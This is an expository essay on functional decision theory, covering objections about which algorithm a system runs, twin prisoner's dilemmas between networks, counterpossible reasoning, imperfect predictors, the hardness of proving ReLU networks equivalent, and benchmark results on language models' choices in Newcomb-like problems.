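These replies show that rejecting facts about which algorithm a system runs would have serious drawbacks, but they don't show that such facts exist. MacAskill could accept those drawbacks. Demski also agreed with MacAskill that a good account of computation should not imply that every process runs very many algorithms, but he didn't offer such an account.

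Another of Demski's replies is more useful to a follower of FDT. He suggests treating claims about what depends on a decision function like probabilities, as part of an agent's view of the world rather than as facts for her to discover. Different people can reasonably assign different probabilities to the same event, but we don't usually call decision theory empty for that reason, because it still determines what each of them should do given her own probabilities. Demski's suggestion fits equation (4), which takes the agent's graph as an input and determines what she should do given that graph.

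Demski admitted that more indeterminacy is still worse than less. It is also harder to know what would show that an agent's graph is wrong than what would show that her probabilities are wrong. If she gives rain a probability of 1% every day and it rains all week, she has a reason to change her mind. But she never sees what would have happened if her decision function had returned something else.

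He pointed to simplified models in which the problem doesn't arise. In one, an agent works out which outcomes are possible from what it can prove about its own program. This gives the agent a precise set of alternatives to compare, even though it will take only one action. But the model starts with a program already written in a formal language, and MacAskill asked how to tell which program a physical object runs.

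At first Demski also argued that CDT has the same problem, because physics is mathematics, so to suppose that physical events were different is to suppose that mathematics was different. Another commenter objected that we can define what happens when we change the state of a physical system without supposing anything impossible. Demski later withdrew the argument.

Another commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* thought the calculators were a bad example because they are clearly isomorphic, meaning that their states can be matched one to one so that their steps correspond. Suppose the agent outputs "two-box" and her simulation outputs "deux boîtes". She can compare a world containing "one-box" and "une boîte" with a world containing "two-box" and "deux boîtes", and the first is better. The simulation also differs from her in weight and speed, but we ignore this because it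 doesn't affect the money. The problem itself therefore gives us a reason to prefer one interpretation, so the choice isn't arbitrary.

A further reply is that subjunctive dependence doesn't require two systems to run the same algorithm. The foreign calculator's display depends on the sum under both of MacAskill's readings, just as the Paris scribe's writing depends on the calculator she watches. Even if the foreign calculator works out the sum and then shows its negative, it would show −7000 if 6288 + 1048 came to 7000. MacAskill anticipated something like this reply and expected the same indeterminacy to affect any account of dependence between different algorithms. He may be right about complicated cases, but the calculator example doesn't demonstrate it.

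### The charge restated in 2026

In June 2026, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog repeated MacAskill's argument, including the examples of the calculators and the economy, in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. The blogger adds that a follower of FDT can't treat two algorithms as the same just because they always give the same output, since FDT distinguishes dependence from mere correlation.

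It also adds a puzzle in which you play a prisoner's dilemma with someone who has been psychologically identical to you until now, and she defects. If you don't share an algorithm, you should defect too. But then you have both acted alike, so it seems you do share one, and you should cooperate. If you cooperate, you have acted differently, so you don't share one, and you should defect.

Bentham's Bulldog anticipates the objection that if one player bases her choice on the other's, the two can't be running the same algorithm. To avoid this, Bentham's Bulldog stipulates that you don't know what the other player did, and asks which act you have most reason to choose given all the facts.

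The puzzle depends on using your present choice to decide whether you and she share an algorithm, which a follower of FDT doesn't need to do. If you both run the same deterministic algorithm on the same inputs and she defects, you will defect too. If your shared past leaves both choices open, then it never established that you run the same algorithm. The puzzle is another reason for FDT to identify agents by the definition of their function rather than by its outputs.

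A reply to the essay on LessWrong proposed that the calculators run the same algorithm because knowing what one shows helps us work out what the other shows. This test is of little use for simple sums, which we can do anyway. But an agent needs it only to find other instances of herself, and while she is deliberating, she doesn't yet know what she will do.

The reply describes a prisoner's dilemma between twins. One sits in a red room and runs on a program in the language C. The other sits in a blue room, and his program is in a language just like C except that upper- and lower-case letters have swapped roles. The first twin reasons as follows:

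1. Suppose that FDT cooperates in my situation. Then there is a series of computing steps that leads from my situation to "cooperate".
2. If I replace "red" with "blue" and "blue" with "red" throughout those steps, each step is still valid. So FDT also cooperates when the agent is in the blue room and the twin is in the red one.
3. Translating a program from one language to the other never changes what it does. So my twin cooperates.
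4. By the same reasoning, if FDT defects in my situation, my twin defects.

Mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection, so he cooperates. He needed only a translation that he could prove correct, not an answer to what the other program's symbols really mean. The two calculators have such a translation too, since adding or removing a minus sign converts one display to the other.

This is the best reply to the charge about notation, and it also helps with the case of the economy. To learn an agent's choice from a rock or from share prices, someone would need a table pairing their states with the agent's choices. Writing that table requires already knowing the choices, so neither would help. Commenters on the essay brought up Chalmers, whose conditions would require some part of the economy to have the same detailed causal structure as a person's brain. One commenter thought this extremely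 unlikely but accepted that, if it happened, the agent's choice would matter to the economy. That seems reasonable, because the economy would then contain something very like the agent's twin.

But an agent can use a translation only to infer something about another system's output. The translation between the outputs of a machine that tests for primes and one that always outputs 0 is trivial, even though the machines work differently. So the reply can support FDT's advice to the twins without settling whether A and B have the same decision theory.

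It also covers only exact translations. Bentham's Bulldog asks how an agent following FDT should think about her brother, or about someone who is almost an exact copy of her, and gives two successive versions of an AI model as another example. There may be no rule that turns her reasoning into her brother's. Demski's suggestion still applies, because the agent can add an arrow to her graph with whatever strength she thinks right, but she needs some basis for choosing that strength. If she goes by how often she and her brother choose alike, Bentham's Bulldog argues, she is following a version of EDT rather than FDT.

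## What functional decision theory advises when a twin chooses alike but computes differently

Suppose Network A follows FDT and plays the twin prisoner's dilemma against Network B. The two always make the same choice, but FDT's advice to A depends on whether B's choice would change if A's decision function returned a different output.

### One variable or two

If A's model of the game has a single variable for both outputs, A cooperates, because setting that variable to "cooperate" earns A $1,000,000 and setting it to "defect" earns $1,000.

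If the model has two unconnected variables, A sets only its own variable. Let *r* be the probability that B cooperates. Cooperating is worth $1,000,000 × *r*. Defecting is worth $1,001,000 × *r* + $1,000 × (1 − *r*), which equals $1,000,000 × *r* + $1,000. Defecting earns A $1,000 more than cooperating whatever B does, so A defects, as a follower of CDT would.

A may not know which model is right. Let *q* be the probability that B's output would match A's, whichever output A's function returned. The two choices are then worth:

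- Cooperate: *q* × $1,000,000
- Defect: *q* × $1,000 + (1 − *q*) × $1,001,000 = $1,001,000 − *q* × $1,000,000

The two choices have equal expected payoffs when 2,000,000 × *q* = 1,001,000, or *q* = 0.5005, which is also Lewis's threshold for the chance of a match. But *q* is the chance that A and B would still agree if A's function returned something else, not the rate at which they have agreed so far.

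Unconnected outputs often match by chance, so a *q* just above one half requires very little confidence in a connection. Let *s* be the probability that one variable governs both outputs. Cooperating gains $999,000 if one variable does govern both and loses $1,000 otherwise, so A should cooperate whenever *s* is above one in a thousand.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a 2026 defence of a modified FDT, has agents weigh possible connections in a similar way. An agent looks for a correspondence between its own decision process and some part of the world, and multiplies the benefit of acting on it by the probability that it is real. It acts on the correspondence only if the result exceeds the expected value, under CDT, of the act CDT recommends. This comparison can go wrong if A starts out sure that B will cooperate. The value of defecting under CDT is then $1,001,000, which is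 more than A can get by cooperating with an exact copy, so A would defect under the rule as written. To avoid this, A also has to account for the connection when it calculates the value of defecting.

The threshold for *s* is low because the payoffs are lopsided. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz describes two prisoners who get one year each if both stay silent and five years each if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. If *q* is the probability that both choose alike, the expected sentence is 10 − 9*q* years for staying silent and 5*q* years for confessing. Silence is better only if *q* is above 10/14, or about 71%.

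### Four versions of Network B

We can build Network B in four ways, each of which makes it choose the same as A in every problem. Assume that both players receive the same description of the game, including how B was built.

If B is an exact copy of A, both outputs come from one function applied to one input, so A's model needs only one variable for them. Soares and Levinstein hold that such outputs match "even counterfactually", so if A's function returned "defect", the copy would defect too. A therefore cooperates.

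B could instead be a table that someone filled in by running A on every problem and writing down its answers. If A's function had returned "defect" for this problem, the table's entry would be "defect" too, so B's output depends on A's function even though B does none of A's calculations. A follower of CDT would defect, because the table is already filled in. A follower of FDT cooperates, provided that the entry records A's answer to the same inputs. If the person filling in the table told A that it was only a rehearsal, or if A's beliefs have changed since then, the entry records A's answer to different inputs.

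In a third case, someone who had never heard of A designed B, but A can prove that the two algorithms always return the same choice. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two species that independently develop and adopt the same theory of rational choice, and suggest that a shared mathematical structure might explain the convergence without any causal connection. On this view, B's output would change with A's, so A should cooperate. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* probably implies the same advice, since it counts a bubble sort and a quicksort as equivalent if they match on the inputs and outputs that matter.

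Finally, B could be a table that someone filled by tossing coins and that happens to match A everywhere. The coins would have landed the same way even if A's function had returned something else, so A defects. The match is like the pink color shared by the calculators in Paris and Tokyo. Since B always matches A, B also defects, and both get $1,000. A would need to know a lot about B's history to believe in such a coincidence, because the chance that a table filled this way would match A on even twenty two-way choices is less than one in a million.

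All four versions are input-output equivalent to A, yet FDT advises A to cooperate with some and defect against another. So input-output equivalence alone doesn't determine what A should do.

For a table, FDT's advice depends on why the table's output matches A's, and B's algorithm doesn't settle that either. The recorded table and the coin-filled table could have identical entries. Both would list "cooperate" for a game with a recorded table and "defect" for a game with a coin-filled one, and both would find their entries by the same steps. They differ only in how the entries got there, and the debate over whether FDT identifies agents by function or by algorithm leaves out this difference.

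### Supposing something impossible

The advice is less clear when B uses an independent algorithm, because A has to reason from a counterpossible, a supposition that is logically impossible. Two equal functions agree in every possible world, so only a counterpossible can separate them. Suppose A can prove that its own definition leads to "cooperate", that B's definition leads to "cooperate", and that A and B always return the same output. If A then supposes that its function returns "defect", it has to give up the first statement and at least one of the other two. If it keeps the proof that the outputs match, it concludes that B would defect. If it keeps its calculation of B's output, it concludes that B would still cooperate and that the two functions would differ. Logic doesn't determine which to keep. An exact copy doesn't raise this problem if A's model contains only one definition for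 both networks.

Schwarz worries that the problem is worse. When mathematicians suppose something false to refute it, they accept everything that follows from it, including contradictions. If A reasons this way, it can conclude both that B would cooperate and that B would defect. In Schwarz's own example, the supposition that FDT recommends two-boxing implies that the second box would be empty, would contain a million dollars, and would contain a round square.

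In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill raises a related objection. The laws of nature depend on mathematics, so the nearest world in which a truth of arithmetic fails might have no atoms or electrons. That world would be worthless whatever the other prisoner did, and it is clearly not the one Yudkowsky and Soares want agents to imagine.

Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures they have neither proved nor refuted, although a false conjecture is as impossible as a false sum. An agent following FDT also needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how a predictor's prediction would change, and people are fairly good at noticing when someone is predicting them. This is reassuring about copies and predictors, but it helps less with an algorithm designed independently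 of A, because everyday experience doesn't tell us which of the two proofs A should give up.

### "This function" and "whatever function I use"

Kocurek (2024), in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, argues that most agents don't need to suppose anything impossible. The phrase "my decision function" can mean the particular function an agent actually uses, or whatever function she uses in the situation she is imagining. The function she actually uses could not have returned anything else. But she could have used a different function, so it is an ordinary possibility that whatever function she uses returns something else.

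The two readings give the same results only for agents who satisfy what Kocurek calls Counterfactual Robustness. Such an agent remains certain that she uses this function even when she supposes that it returns a different output. Few people meet this condition, since few know which function describes their decisions. Kocurek's possible exceptions include someone who has learned it from years of therapy or from brain scans, and a theorist so convinced of one decision theory that she would follow it whatever it recommended. An artificial agent that can read its own source code might also satisfy the condition.

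Schwarz had made a similar proposal in 2018. He suggested that an agent suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem", where "A" is an act. This is a contingent fact about her, since some possible agents choose that act. Schwarz noted that Yudkowsky and Soares instead hold fixed the agent's certainty that she follows FDT and don't explain why.

Here is how the two readings apply to the four versions of B:

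| Version of B | If this function returned something else | If A used a function that returned something else |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | B changes | B changes if the copy would have had the new function too |
| Table filled from A's answers | B changes | B changes if A already used the new function at the time |
| Independent algorithm, provably equal | B changes if A keeps the proof that they match | B stays the same |
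| Coin-filled table | B stays the same | B stays the same |

If a stranger designed the twin's algorithm independently, then on the contingent reading A should defect, because the stranger's design would have been the same if A had used another function. On the reading Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, A has at least some reason to cooperate. Kocurek argues that the contingent reading still recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the smoking lesion problem. That seems right for Newcomb's problem, because the predictor studies the agent and would have studied whatever function the agent used. But Kocurek treats decision algorithms as functions and sets aside cases in which several algorithms compute the same function.

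The contingent reading also leaves open whether an exact copy of A would have changed if A had used a different function. If A's designers had written different code, a copy made from that code would have been different too, but if a fault had altered only A's machine, the copy would have stayed the same. Schwarz's proposal has the same gap, because A also needs to know why it would be the kind of agent who defects.

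For agents who do need counterpossibles, Kocurek describes several existing accounts. Some add impossible worlds to the possible ones and rank them all by similarity. Others extend causal graphs to include mathematical facts. Kocurek favours an approach that reinterprets words. A supposes that its function returns "defect" by letting the function's name stand for a different function that does return "defect". A then checks whether B also defects under this interpretation.

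This helps with another of Schwarz's worries, that an agent who supposes something impossible would have incoherent probabilities. If she supposes that her function returns "defect" but stays certain of the arithmetic that rules this out, her certainties contradict her supposition. Kocurek replies that words such as "not" can change their meaning inside the supposition while keeping their usual meaning for the theorist who describes it. The agent's probabilities can then still obey the standard rules in the theorist's language.

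Reinterpretation works well for an exact copy if A's model has one name for both functions, since changing what the name stands for changes both. But if the independent algorithm has its own name, A can reinterpret one name without changing the other. Kocurek accepts that context determines which reinterpretations are reasonable, so part of the problem remains. Kocurek suggests that artificial agents could learn which dependencies to assume by finding out which assumptions work best in typical situations.

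### Agents that decide by proof

In modal updateless decision theory, the simplified model that Demski mentioned to MacAskill, an agent reasons from what it can prove. The name comes from the modal logic of provability, in which a statement counts as possible if the agent cannot disprove it.

In a simple version, the agent goes through the outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it tries to prove "if I take this action, I get this outcome" for each available action. It takes the first action for which it finds a proof.

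Suppose A decides in this way and B is an exact copy. A's best outcome is $1,001,000, which it would get by defecting while B cooperates. A knows that B's output equals its own, so it has no ordinary way to prove that defecting leads to this outcome. But in logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false, so if A could prove that it won't defect, it could also prove "if I defect, I get $1,001,000". A would then defect, which contradicts what it had proved. So if A's logic proves only true statements, it contains no such proof. A moves on to the next outcome, $1,000,000. It can prove that if it cooperates, B cooperates and it gets this amount, so it cooperates.

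The argument requires a proof that the outputs are equal but doesn't require identical code, so it also works for the independent algorithm. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* cites related 2014 work by Barasz and colleagues on "modal agents", which can cooperate with each other even if their code differs.

Against the recorded table, A's choice depends on how A's model describes B's entry. If the model defines the entry as "whatever my program returns for this problem", A can link the outputs and cooperate. If the model lists the entry as a bare fact, A can prove that defecting earns $1,000 more than cooperating whatever the entry is, so A defects. A table filled by coin flips has no description that mentions A's program, so A defects against that too.

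As in timeless decision theory, if B equals A but A can't prove it, A has no basis for linking their choices. Demski calls the general problem of specifying such suppositions a grave difficulty, and would consider it close to damning if another theory could avoid it. He doubts any can. A follower of EDT, for example, needs a way to evaluate an action she can already prove she won't take.

### Predictors that are only sometimes right

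Yudkowsky and Soares don't require perfect agreement, which is rare. If a cosmic ray might strike one of two calculators, their outputs still depend on the same sum, but less reliably. FDT recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem even though the predictor is wrong 1% of the time.

DragonGod thought that FDT could not handle a predictor whose function differs from the agent's but is usually right. Suppose an agent runs *f*, a correct decision algorithm, and the predictor runs *f′*, a greedy one that takes whatever looks best at each step and gets 95% of problems right. DragonGod concluded that FDT would not recommend one-boxing, because *f* and *f′* are different functions. He proposed an "evidential functional decision theory", which uses the probability that the two functions return the same output on the given problem. If that probability is 95%, one-boxing is worth $950,000 on average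 and two-boxing $51,000.

Armstrong suggested treating this as uncertainty about the predictor's input-output map. Whether that helps depends on why *f′* is usually right. If *f′* is a shortened version of *f* that skips steps which rarely matter, most changes that would alter the output of *f* would also alter the output of *f′*, and *q* could be close to 95%. If *f′* relies on something unrelated to the steps of *f*, the predictor could be right just as often, but *q* could be close to one half.

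DragonGod says his theory would still ignore spurious correlations, but the post offers no test for identifying them. An example from Bentham's Bulldog shows that counting only correlations with other algorithms is not enough to exclude them. In a modified smoking lesion problem, an algorithm checks whether you have the lesion. If you do, it damages your health and makes you more likely to smoke. Your choice now correlates with the algorithm's output, but refraining from smoking helps no more than it did in the original problem.

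MacAskill describes predictors who know much less about the agent. One might know only whether the agent is Scottish or English, and that Scots tend to take one box while the English tend to take both. Another might have seen how the agent behaved in the past, or have painted the transparent box the agent's favourite colour to make it hard to leave behind. None of these predictors runs anything like the agent's algorithm, so on the most natural reading, FDT treats their success as mere correlation and recommends two-boxing. But a predictor only has to be a little better than chance to create a Newcomb problem, and most ways of predicting people are like these. MacAskill therefore thinks FDT recommends two-boxing in most versions of the problem that motivated it.

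Demski thought a follower of FDT could accept this. Some problems, such as the version with transparent boxes, are Newcomb problems for FDT but not for EDT, so others could be Newcomb problems for EDT but not for FDT. MacAskill answered that the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor ran a simulation. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* replies that the original motivation doesn't matter as long as FDT gives the right answer, and that two-boxing is right if the agent's decision procedure has no influence on the prediction.

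Demski also doubted that nationality would be completely unconnected to the choice. Suppose the agent is Scottish and takes both boxes partly because of a fairy tale that 10% of Scots read as children. If she imagines taking one box, she should perhaps imagine the other readers of the tale doing so too. The prediction is based on what most Scots do, so ten more percentage points would change it if 45% of Scots already take one box, but not if 70% do.

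*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* recommends that Scots take both boxes, because the predictor will expect them to take only one and they will get the contents of both. But if the predictor keeps checking how Scots choose, she will stop filling their boxes once enough of them follow this advice. If they all follow FDT and reason alike, their shared function affects her future predictions, which gives them a reason to take one box.

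### Small changes that reverse the advice

MacAskill also objects that FDT's advice changes too abruptly at the line between prediction and mere correlation. He imagines a physical process, like the smoking lesion, that makes people inclined to take one box and also causes money to appear in it. FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose the money instead comes from a person who examines the process and fills the box if she sees that it will make the agent take only one. MacAskill expects supporters of FDT to switch to recommending one-boxing here, which seems arbitrary. It is also unclear what they should recommend if she barely understands what she is doing.

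Supporters of FDT don't have to accept that description. A prediction based only on a lesion or a gene doesn't depend on the agent's decision function any more than the lesion does, so FDT can recommend two-boxing in both cases. But in MacAskill's second series of cases, the process itself gradually becomes more complicated until it resembles a predictor, and at some point a tiny physical change must reverse FDT's advice.

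Demski replied that every theory of expected utility has points where a small change reverses its advice. If one act is worth 0.999 and another is worth 1, a very small change can make the first act the better one. CDT can also reverse its advice after a slight change to a coin that determines which of two causal structures an agent faces.

This is a good answer if dependence comes in degrees. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, raising *q* from 0.49 to 0.51 raises the value of cooperating from $490,000 to $510,000 and lowers the value of defecting from $511,000 to $491,000. The advice reverses at 0.5005, where both acts are worth $500,500, so it makes no difference which one A chooses.

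If dependence is all or nothing, a tiny change could take A from losing $1,000 by cooperating to gaining $999,000. Demski's examples don't cover a jump in the values themselves. Followers of CDT accept some jumps like this. For example, cutting a thin wire can make a switch useless, and nobody thinks it is a mistake to care about the wire. But cutting the wire changes what happens when someone presses the switch, while it is harder to say what changes when a process becomes just complicated enough to count as running A's function.

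*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* accepts that the advice can reverse more than once. An agent should take both boxes if the predictor knows only her nationality, and usually also if the predictor is a shrewd person relying on instinct. She should take one box if the predictor simulates her. But if she is clever enough to tell whether she is in the simulation, she should take one box when she is simulated and both when she is real. On this account, the advice reverses each time because what the agent can achieve through the prediction has changed.

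### Two predictors who always agree

Bentham's Bulldog made a sharper version of the objection in 2026, using two predictors who always give the same answer. In the example, a gene goes with two-boxing in 99.9% of cases. The first box contains either $3,000 or nothing, and the second contains $1,000. One predictor looks for the gene and puts the $3,000 in the first box only if the agent doesn't have it. The other simulates the agent and puts in the money only if the simulation takes one box. The simulation is also 99.9% accurate, and it is wrong about exactly the same people as the gene test. *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems* had described a similar predictor who reads DNA, but without a matching simulation.

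Bentham's Bulldog says FDT recommends taking both boxes if the predictor looks for the gene and only the first box if she runs the simulation. If the predictor uses the gene, taking both is worth an extra $1,000 whatever the first box contains. If the simulation depends on the agent's function, taking one box is worth $2,997 and taking both is worth $1,003. This difference in advice violates a principle Bentham's Bulldog finds obvious: if two methods always give the same predictions, it shouldn't matter which one the predictor used.

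To support the principle, Bentham's Bulldog imagines that both methods send a signal to the box and the first to arrive determines how much money goes in. Since the signals are always the same, it surely doesn't matter which arrives first. But on the reading of FDT that Bentham's Bulldog criticises, a follower of the theory should take one box only if she thinks there is more than about a one-in-three chance that the simulation's signal will arrive first.

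Supporters of FDT have disagreed about how to respond. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* accepts that the two predictors call for different choices. An agent could show that the simulation follows her decision process, but to show the same for the gene, she would have to see it change depending on her decision. The paper suggests randomised trials to test whether a predictor tracks decisions or only relies on something that correlates with them.

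A commenter on the essay argued instead that FDT recommends taking both boxes in both cases. A person's choice depends on her genes and on what FDT recommends. If the simulation is wrong whenever the gene is wrong, it must depend on the gene and not on FDT's recommendation, so a follower of FDT has no more influence over the simulation than over her DNA.

Which response is right depends on what "always" covers. If it covers only the people who actually play, the two methods could still disagree about what would happen if someone's function returned a different output. The prediction from a faithful simulation would change and the prediction from the gene would not, so FDT would give different advice in the two cases. If "always" covers that hypothetical too, the simulation is not tracking the agent's function, and FDT recommends two-boxing in both cases. The agent's function and the coin-filled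 table are related in the same way as the faithful simulation and the gene, since their outputs match without depending on each other.

The principle seems less obvious when we apply it to things other than predictions. Suppose a lamp has always come on exactly when a woman pressed a switch, but she doesn't know whether the switch or a timer controls it. Whether she should press the switch to get light still depends on which one controls the lamp. Bentham's Bulldog, who thinks CDT is probably correct, would presumably agree. The obvious reply is that pressing a switch can cause a lamp to light, whereas choosing a box can't cause either prediction. But CDT and FDT disagree about whether only causal influence should matter to a choice.

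## Agreement on tested problems and agreement on all problems

Networks A and B make the same choice in every problem because we assumed that they do. With two real networks, a tester can try only some problems, and the ones she picks determine which decision theories she can tell apart. Here is what CDT, standard EDT and FDT recommend in four of them:

| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
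| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes | One box | One box |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Refrain | Smoke |
| Transparent Newcomb problem, box B full | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box |

EDT and FDT give the same answer in Newcomb's problem and in the twin prisoner's dilemma, so testing on both separates the three theories no better than testing on Newcomb's problem alone. The smoking lesion separates EDT from FDT, but CDT and FDT give the same answer in it. The transparent Newcomb problem also separates EDT from FDT, but CDT and EDT give the same answer in it. Any pair of problems from the table except Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma distinguishes all three theories.

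A tester might not think to include the smoking lesion. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Gibbard and Harper argued in 1978 that a rational agent must either take two boxes and smoke, or take one box and refrain. If that were right, testing Newcomb's problem alone would be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that even a follower of CDT treats the two problems differently if she can bind herself in advance. She would commit to one-boxing before the predictor makes its prediction, because that would cause the predictor to fill the box, but she would refuse to commit to not smoking, because that would not affect the lesion.

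Four problems with two options each allow sixteen sets of answers, and the three theories produce three of them. Even a system that gives all of FDT's answers might not follow FDT, because it could pick whichever action comes first alphabetically in all problems outside these four.

A longer test puts a tighter limit on how often two networks could disagree, but only on problems of the kind it contains. If the networks agree on all 130 problems drawn at random from a large collection, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than about 2.3% of the collection. That calculation doesn't apply to problems outside the collection, or to a test whose author wrote the problems by hand to bring out particular disagreements.

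### From a prompt to a decision problem

The table also assumes that the agent knows what kind of problem she faces. FDT's equation takes as inputs her beliefs and a map of what depends on what. A network receives only text or numbers and has to work out the payoffs and dependencies from them. Its choice therefore depends on how it interprets the problem as well as on its decision theory.

Suppose a follower of CDT reads Newcomb's problem and wrongly concludes that leaving the $1,000 behind causes the million to appear. By CDT's formula, one-boxing is then worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, so she takes one box. If she makes the same mistake about her twin, she cooperates. She still smokes in the smoking lesion problem, as long as she understands that smoking doesn't cause the cancer. All three answers match FDT's. Her answer differs only in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem,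 where she takes both boxes because she can see the million.

Two networks could even agree on every prompt and still represent the problems differently. Lewis argued that the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same puzzle. One network might turn every twin prisoner's dilemma into a Newcomb problem before evaluating it, while another does the reverse. Their choices would always match, but the first would represent a predictor where the second represented a twin.

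The opposite can happen too: two networks can follow one theory and disagree about a prompt. Kundu and colleagues found an example in the written reasoning of language models that played the prisoner's dilemma. Some models read a similarity score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. They then had to assume something about what she would do otherwise. Most often they assumed that she would defect, but in a few cases they assumed that she would do the opposite of what they did. With the payoffs of the twin prisoner's dilemma and a score of 30%, the expected values are:

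| If the other player doesn't match | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| She defects | $300,000 | $1,000 |
| She does the opposite | $300,000 | $701,000 |

Two followers of EDT who read the score in these two ways would make different choices here. At a score of 100%, both would cooperate, so a tester who used only exact copies would not notice the difference.

Wording can also change a single model's choices. Some models in these experiments cooperated much less when the score described the players' differences instead of what they had in common. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, cooperated most (70% of the time) at 80% similarity and never cooperated at higher similarity. When the prompt named a benchmark as the source of the score, its cooperation rose steadily with similarity. The layout of the payoffs can matter too. *Large language models converge on competitive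 rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) describes the payoffs in sentences because earlier research had found that a payoff matrix distorts models' play more.

People may be no more consistent. In Parfit's hitchhiker problem, a driver finds an agent dying in the desert and offers a lift if the agent will pay $1,000 once they reach the city. The driver can't enforce the deal but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that paying the driver is exactly equivalent to taking one box in the transparent Newcomb problem. CDT and EDT recommend against both actions, and FDT recommends both. Yet some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem.

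Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this to framing, and note that refusing to pay also means betraying someone who saved your life. If a follower of CDT minds that betrayal more than losing $1,000, she should pay the driver and take both boxes. She would be applying one theory correctly to two problems with different payoffs for her.

A model's beliefs may also shift from one prompt to the next. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, describe a test in which one copy of a model gives the probability of a claim and another copy gives the probability that both that claim and a second one are true. The second probability should never be higher than the first. Even the best models score well below perfect on this and similar checks. When a model chooses differently in two versions of a problem, it may be because the probabilities it used changed.

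### Proving agreement on every input

No list of questions is complete, so a tester might try to prove that two systems agree everywhere. Schipper's argument about choices implies that no method can do this for every pair of programs.

Neural networks of a fixed size are easier, at least in principle. Many consist of ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Here are two small networks built from such units:

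- First network: ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)
- Second network: ReLU(2*x*) + ReLU(−*x*) − ReLU(*x*)

If *x* is positive, the first gives *x* and the second gives 2*x* − *x*, which is also *x*. If *x* is negative, both give −*x*. If *x* is zero, both give zero. Checking these three cases proves that they agree on infinitely many inputs.

The same method works for larger networks. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) explains that once we fix which units are on and off, a question about the network becomes a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. The difficulty is the number of on-off patterns to check, since a hundred units have 2¹⁰⁰ of them, or about 10³⁰.

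We can compare two networks quickly if they have one hidden layer (a layer of units between input and output), but probably not if they have more. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that the time needed to compare two networks with one hidden layer grows only polynomially with their size. With any fixed number of hidden layers from two upwards, the problem is coNP-complete, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

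The proof first combines the two networks into one that calculates the difference between their outputs, which is always zero if and only if the two networks agree everywhere. One can also turn any logical formula into a network whose output is nonzero for some input if and only if the formula can be true. A fast test for agreement would therefore also be a fast test of whether a formula can be true, which is one of the best-known hard problems in computer science.

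A single problem on which two networks make different choices proves that they disagree, though finding one may be hard. Except in special cases, nobody knows a comparably short way to prove that they agree on every problem.

*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) shows that proving two networks' outputs equal to within a set tolerance is also coNP-complete. Closeness is the wrong standard for A and B, though, because they can choose the same action with very different outputs. In Newcomb's problem, A's outputs might be 990,000 for taking one box and 11,000 for taking two, while B's might be 1 and 0. Both networks give taking one box the highest output. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) uses the term "top-1 equivalence" for agreement on which output is highest. The earlier hardness proof does not carry over directly to this property,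 because a counterexample now needs a different output to be strictly the largest.

*The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) gives a fast test of exact agreement for networks that have a particular "bottleneck" shape and whose weights are free of special coincidences. Dropping either condition makes the problem coNP-hard. All these results are about the worst case, so a particular pair of networks could still be easy to compare.

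Language models are much bigger than the networks in these proofs. A vocabulary of 100,000 words and word fragments allows 10⁵⁰⁰ different prompts that are 100 items long. Most models also pick their words partly at random, so a tester has to compare how often each model makes each choice. Kundu and colleagues took ten answers in each setting. A model that cooperates 20% of the time would defect in all ten answers about one time in nine.

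### What language models choose in Newcomb-like problems

In practice, researchers therefore test models on a sample of problems. Oesterheld and colleagues published the dataset behind DTBench in 2024. Its 407 capability questions, such as what CDT would recommend in a given situation, have correct answers, and random guessing would score 40%, according to Epoch AI. The study found that models that scored better on these questions tended to side with EDT on the questions about their own choices.

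Models have since come to answer nearly all the capability questions correctly. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, gets 98% right, according to Cooper and colleagues. So when its answers favor one theory over another, it is unlikely to be mistaken about what each theory recommends.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5, confirms the 2024 finding on newer models. It also reports that letting a model reason for longer raised both its score and its agreement with EDT. This effect complicates the idea that a model has one map from problems to choices, because the same network can give different answers at different settings. It also suggests that these models don't simply retrieve a stored choice as soon as they read the question. But longer reasoning also gives a model more time to recall what philosophers have written,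 so the effect doesn't show that the model is comparing hypotheticals.

The dataset scores agreement with CDT and EDT only. Anthropic therefore looked at what Mythos 5 wrote while it was reasoning, and found 102 transcripts in which it worked out what FDT or a closely related theory would recommend:

| What Mythos 5 thought FDT recommends | Transcripts | Times it chose that answer |
|---|---|---|
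| The same as EDT, against CDT | 90 | 90 |
| The same as CDT, against EDT | 12 | 10 |

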